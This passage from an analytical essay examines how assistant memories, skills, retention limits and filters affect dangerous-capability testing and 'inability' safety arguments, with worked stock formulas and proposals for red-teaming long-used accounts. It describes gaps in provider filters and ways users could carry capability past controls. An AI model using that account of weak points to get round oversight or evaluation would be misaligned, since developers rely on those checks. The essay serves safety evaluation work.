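Skills are also easier to inspect than memories. Where available, an admin page shows who owns each skill, who can use it, when it was last changed and how often it was used in the past 30 days. An administrator who found a script for scanning other companies' networks could see that it had run 40 times that month, download it and delete it for everyone. This comes closer to a capability control than anything in the memory settings, but skills in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may fall under different rules, and anyone who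 downloaded a copy before the deletion would still have it.

Google is more cautious by default in Gemini Enterprise, its assistant for organisations. According to Google's *Manage skills*, skills are off until an administrator turns them on, and the administrator can require approval before users share them.

A provider could also limit capability by filtering what the assistant saves, but Claude's filters mainly check for personal information. They might not block a note on how to disable a hospital's backups.

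Two other filters come closer to checking what a note would let someone do. In an older, undated help page, Google tells users that Gemini won't save a detail if its systems detect a possible violation of Google's terms, which include a policy on prohibited uses. OpenAI scans skills that users upload and may block any that appear risky. Google describes its filter only for details that users ask Gemini to save, and OpenAI describes its scan only for uploads, not for skills that users create in a chat. Neither company gives an error rate. Filters like these could matter more than a time limit, because even one dangerous procedure is a problem as soon as the assistant saves it.

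### Two procedures a day

An invented example shows what a time limit can do. Suppose an assistant saves two useful procedures every day, such as the steps for an export or a script that cleans up a spreadsheet. If $r$ is the number of procedures saved per day, $T$ the number of days before each one expires, and $t$ the age of the account in days, the number in the store is

$$N(t) = r \cdot \min(t, T).$$

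Gemini's automatic deletion periods are 3, 18 and 36 months. At $r = 2$ procedures per day and with 30-day months, they cap the stock at 180, 1,080 and 2,160 procedures, respectively.

Expiry caps the stock of procedures only if the procedures themselves expire, since they are memories derived from the original chats. If only the chats expire, the stock equals $rt$ and keeps growing.

| Age of the account | 3-month limit | 18-month limit | 36-month limit | Only the chats expire |
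|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 180 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| 1 year | 180 | 720 | 720 | 720 |
| 18 months | 180 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| 3 years | 180 | 1,080 | 2,160 | 2,160 |
| 5 years | 180 | 1,080 | 2,160 | 3,600 |

By default, Gemini deletes chats after 18 months. That may be reasonable for privacy, since people often want to look up last year's chats, but a limit on capability would need to take effect sooner.

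Gemini has both kinds of store. Automatic deletion probably limits its profile of the user, since Gemini stops using a chat for personalisation once the chat is deleted. Instructions and task files don't expire with the chats, so any procedures in them belong in the last column.

Claude moved into the last column in 2026, when its memories began to last longer than the chats they came from. An organisation could therefore go from a capped store of memories to an uncapped one without changing its retention period. Chats and saved memories in personal ChatGPT accounts do not expire by default, and OpenAI recommends saved memories for anything users want ChatGPT to always remember.

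Even if a retention limit also covers memories derived from chats, an assistant may keep a procedure past the limit because each use can record the steps again. When a user exports the accounts in April, the assistant follows the steps from March, and the April chat then contains them too. With a three-month limit, the assistant could keep the steps for a monthly export indefinitely but lose those for an annual tax return, while with an 18-month limit it could keep both.

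If a share $q$ of the procedures renew themselves like this, the stock becomes

$$N(t) = q\,r\,t + (1-q)\,r \cdot \min(t, T).$$

With a three-month limit and $q = 0.25$, the assistant has 1,035 procedures after five years, not 180, and they are the ones people use most.

Users could limit the number of stored procedures by hand. To keep it from growing, they would have to delete two procedures a day and find every copy. Resetting the memory every three months is easier. The number would climb to 180 before each reset and average about 90, half the level under automatic three-month expiry. But users have to remember to reset the memory, and someone who wants the assistant to keep a dangerous method has no reason to do so.

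The number of stored procedures is a poor measure of an assistant's ability. In the experiment by Suzgun and colleagues, one stored program accounted for almost all of GPT-4o's improvement on arithmetic puzzles, and a cap of 180 leaves ample room for a program like that.

### Safety copies limit what the provider holds

Providers normally keep a private chat for only 72 hours or 30 days, but these limits have almost no effect on the capability an assistant can accumulate.

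If a user has five private chats a day, Google, which keeps them for 72 hours, would hold about 15 at any time, while a provider that keeps them for 30 days would hold about 150. Neither provider's assistant can use these chats in later conversations unless the user has saved them. Shortening retention from 30 days to 72 hours would therefore remove nine tenths of the provider's copies without making the assistant less capable, and would leave less for an investigator to read.

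Private chats limit the capability an assistant can accumulate because they write no memory. Turning off Keep activity in Gemini has a similar effect, since new chats stay out of the saved activity that Gemini uses to build its profile. According to Google, this also makes the remote browser, the remote computer and many connected apps unavailable. Keep activity is therefore one of the broader controls on a personal account, although turning it off doesn't delete the code and files already on the remote computer. Turning it back on restores access to previously connected apps.

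### What an inability argument could claim

In an inability argument, a developer has to show that a system will stay incapable of a dangerous task throughout its use, not just on the day of the test. Let $C(M)$ be how well the system performs the task with memory store $M$, and let $d$ be the level at which its performance becomes dangerous. A test without memory can show that $C(\varnothing) < d$, where $\varnothing$ is the empty store. For a product with memory, the developer needs

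$$C(M) < d \quad \text{for every } M \in \mathcal{M},$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ contains every store that an account could come to have. A memory control helps by making $\mathcal{M}$ smaller.

An Unpersonalized ChatGPT session leaves the assistant with close to an empty memory store. If the testers used the same model and tools, and gave it as much help in the prompt as a skilled user would, their result should apply fairly well to such a session. The user can still teach the model during the session, but a red team can do that too. Ding and colleagues point out that an agent that resets after every task automatically satisfies rules such as extending a deletion to derived records, because it has no derived records. An Unpersonalized chat offers the same simplicity for one conversation.

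The fit is poor for an account that someone has used for years, because its store probably contains notes the developer never tested. A three-month limit makes $\mathcal{M}$ smaller but still leaves an enormous number of possible stores with up to 180 procedures. A claim that the product cannot do the dangerous task is false if even one account can do it, so the claim has to hold for the most unusual accounts too.

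The developer could try to narrow the claim by withholding memory whenever a conversation turned to pathogens or malware. A test without memory would then reflect the assistant's capability in the conversations that matter most. But the argument would also depend on a filter recognising those conversations, so it would no longer rest on the assistant's inability alone. Virologists and security staff would also lose saved context in the work where they most wanted it.

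A developer might instead claim that resetting an account returns the assistant to the ability it had at release. For that to be true, the reset must do more than empty the memory page. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deleting a record from removing its influence on everything that depends on it. The survey also treats learned abilities, such as using a particular tool, as possible targets for removal.

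One of their conditions for a successful removal is

$$V_{p,a,h} \le \epsilon_p.$$

Here $V$ measures how much influence remains, $p$ is a path by which it could return, $a$ is the method someone uses to try to recover it, $h$ is the time since the removal, and $\epsilon_p$ is the largest amount the evaluators will accept. The condition must hold for every path, recovery method and time in the test plan. The system must also keep its useful abilities and change little in other ways. If the evaluators skip a required check, the claim remains unsupported.

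For the accounting export, a tester would first measure how often a new account completes the task, since the model might manage it without memory. After a reset, the tester would try the task through memory, chat search, files and skills, using both a plain request and "do it the way we did in spring". A month later, after new conversations, they would repeat the test in case the product had rebuilt the method from an old chat. The audit by Jarin and colleagues covered part of this for personal facts, and some products still revealed details two days after deletion. If deleting a procedure failed in the same way, the assistant would keep the capability.

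Some paths are outside the provider's control. Xu and colleagues warn that another service's confirmation of a deletion does not verify that the data is gone. If the assistant has sent its script to a connected app, the developer can't claim that the reset covers that copy without some way to inspect it.

### Testing an assistant with a history

OpenAI scores its new memory on recall, preferences and up-to-date answers, and it tests its safety summaries on responses to people at risk. Anthropic says on its help page that it evaluates memory to help keep users safe, but doesn't describe the evaluations there. None of this shows how the assistant in a long-used account would perform on a test of hacking or weapons knowledge.

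That result would belong in a system card, the report a developer publishes about a model, or in the evaluation reports that accompany a safety framework. It would also be useful in a risk report under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Readers would need to know which memory stores the testers turned on, what they put in them, and how the same model performed with those stores empty. Saying only that testers gave the model "tools and memory" would not be enough, because the memory could have been empty.

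One way to fill the stores is to replay months of invented conversations and let the product write its own notes. Testers could then run the dangerous-capability test on a copy of the account. Ding and colleagues' proposed evaluation protocol already works with a stream of events and snapshots of the stored state, although it scores whether the system updates and repairs its records properly, not whether the system has become dangerous. Replaying a history tests the whole process, including the loss of details when the product writes a summary. But each invented history represents only one way a person might have used the product.

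Experts could also write the best notes they can and put them straight into the memory store. If the model still fails, ordinary users' notes are less likely to make it succeed. That failure would give the developer more confidence than replaying one history, but the test may exaggerate the risk because a consumer assistant might never save notes that good. The test also won't reveal methods the experts haven't thought of. A developer could reasonably start with expert notes and use replay only if the model came close to the danger level.

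### A determined user can paste the notes

The most serious objection is that these controls may make little difference to someone who wants to cause harm. They can keep their methods in a document on their own computer and paste the relevant page into any chat, including an Unpersonalized one. Turning memory off, resetting it or letting it expire does not affect the document. Providers' import and export tools make copying even easier. Agents can also keep notes in places that no memory setting covers, such as ordinary project files.

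OpenAI's *Using skills* (2026) presents skills as a solution for users who already paste in the same prompt or template repeatedly, so pasted instructions must work well enough for people to keep using them. A procedure in the context window helps the model about as much whether the product or the user put it there.

Pasting becomes harder as the collection grows. At 200 words each, 180 procedures come to 36,000 words, which a user could organise in a single document. A 36-month limit allows 2,160 procedures, or 432,000 words, several times the length of a typical novel. The user would have to find the right procedure each time, which the product's memory otherwise does for them. A simple search program on their own computer could also do this, so the difficulty is only an inconvenience.

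The objection refutes the claim that memory controls can stop a determined and organised user. It also means that a red team testing for misuse should paste in expert notes even if the product has no memory. If the model becomes dangerous with those notes, a shorter retention window won't make it safe.

The objection is weaker when nobody set out to build up a capability. Dash and colleagues found that only 4% of ChatGPT's saved entries followed a detected request to remember something. A biologist might discuss laboratory problems with an assistant for a year and never make a file of the solutions, while the product saves some of them in the background. The biologist may not realize that the assistant now has more information about a risky technique than it did at release. Someone who broke into the account could get help based on those notes without knowing what to paste.

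A default setting also affects far more people than a document kept by one person. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, so at a hypothetical rate of one account in a million, 1,200 accounts would come to hold a dangerous method without anyone intending it. Many of those users would be professionals who pose no threat, but the example shows why a rare outcome can matter to a developer. Shorter expiry for derived memories or a filter on dangerous procedures would reduce that number, although a determined user could get around either one.

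The provider can also examine the memories it stores, which it can't do with documents on users' computers. With the owners' consent, it could test copies of long-used accounts to see whether the stored notes raise the model's score on dangerous tasks. If they do, the provider could change what the product saves before the same thing happens in more accounts. Otherwise, it would have some evidence that ordinary use adds little to the model's dangerous capabilities.

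The number of accounts strengthens this reply only up to a point. If a thousand accounts each contain one step of a method, no assistant gets the whole method, because personal memories normally stay separate. The steps would have to be combined somewhere, such as in a shared project, a published skill or a model that the company trains on users' chats. The controls on sharing and training therefore matter as much here as the ones on personal memory.
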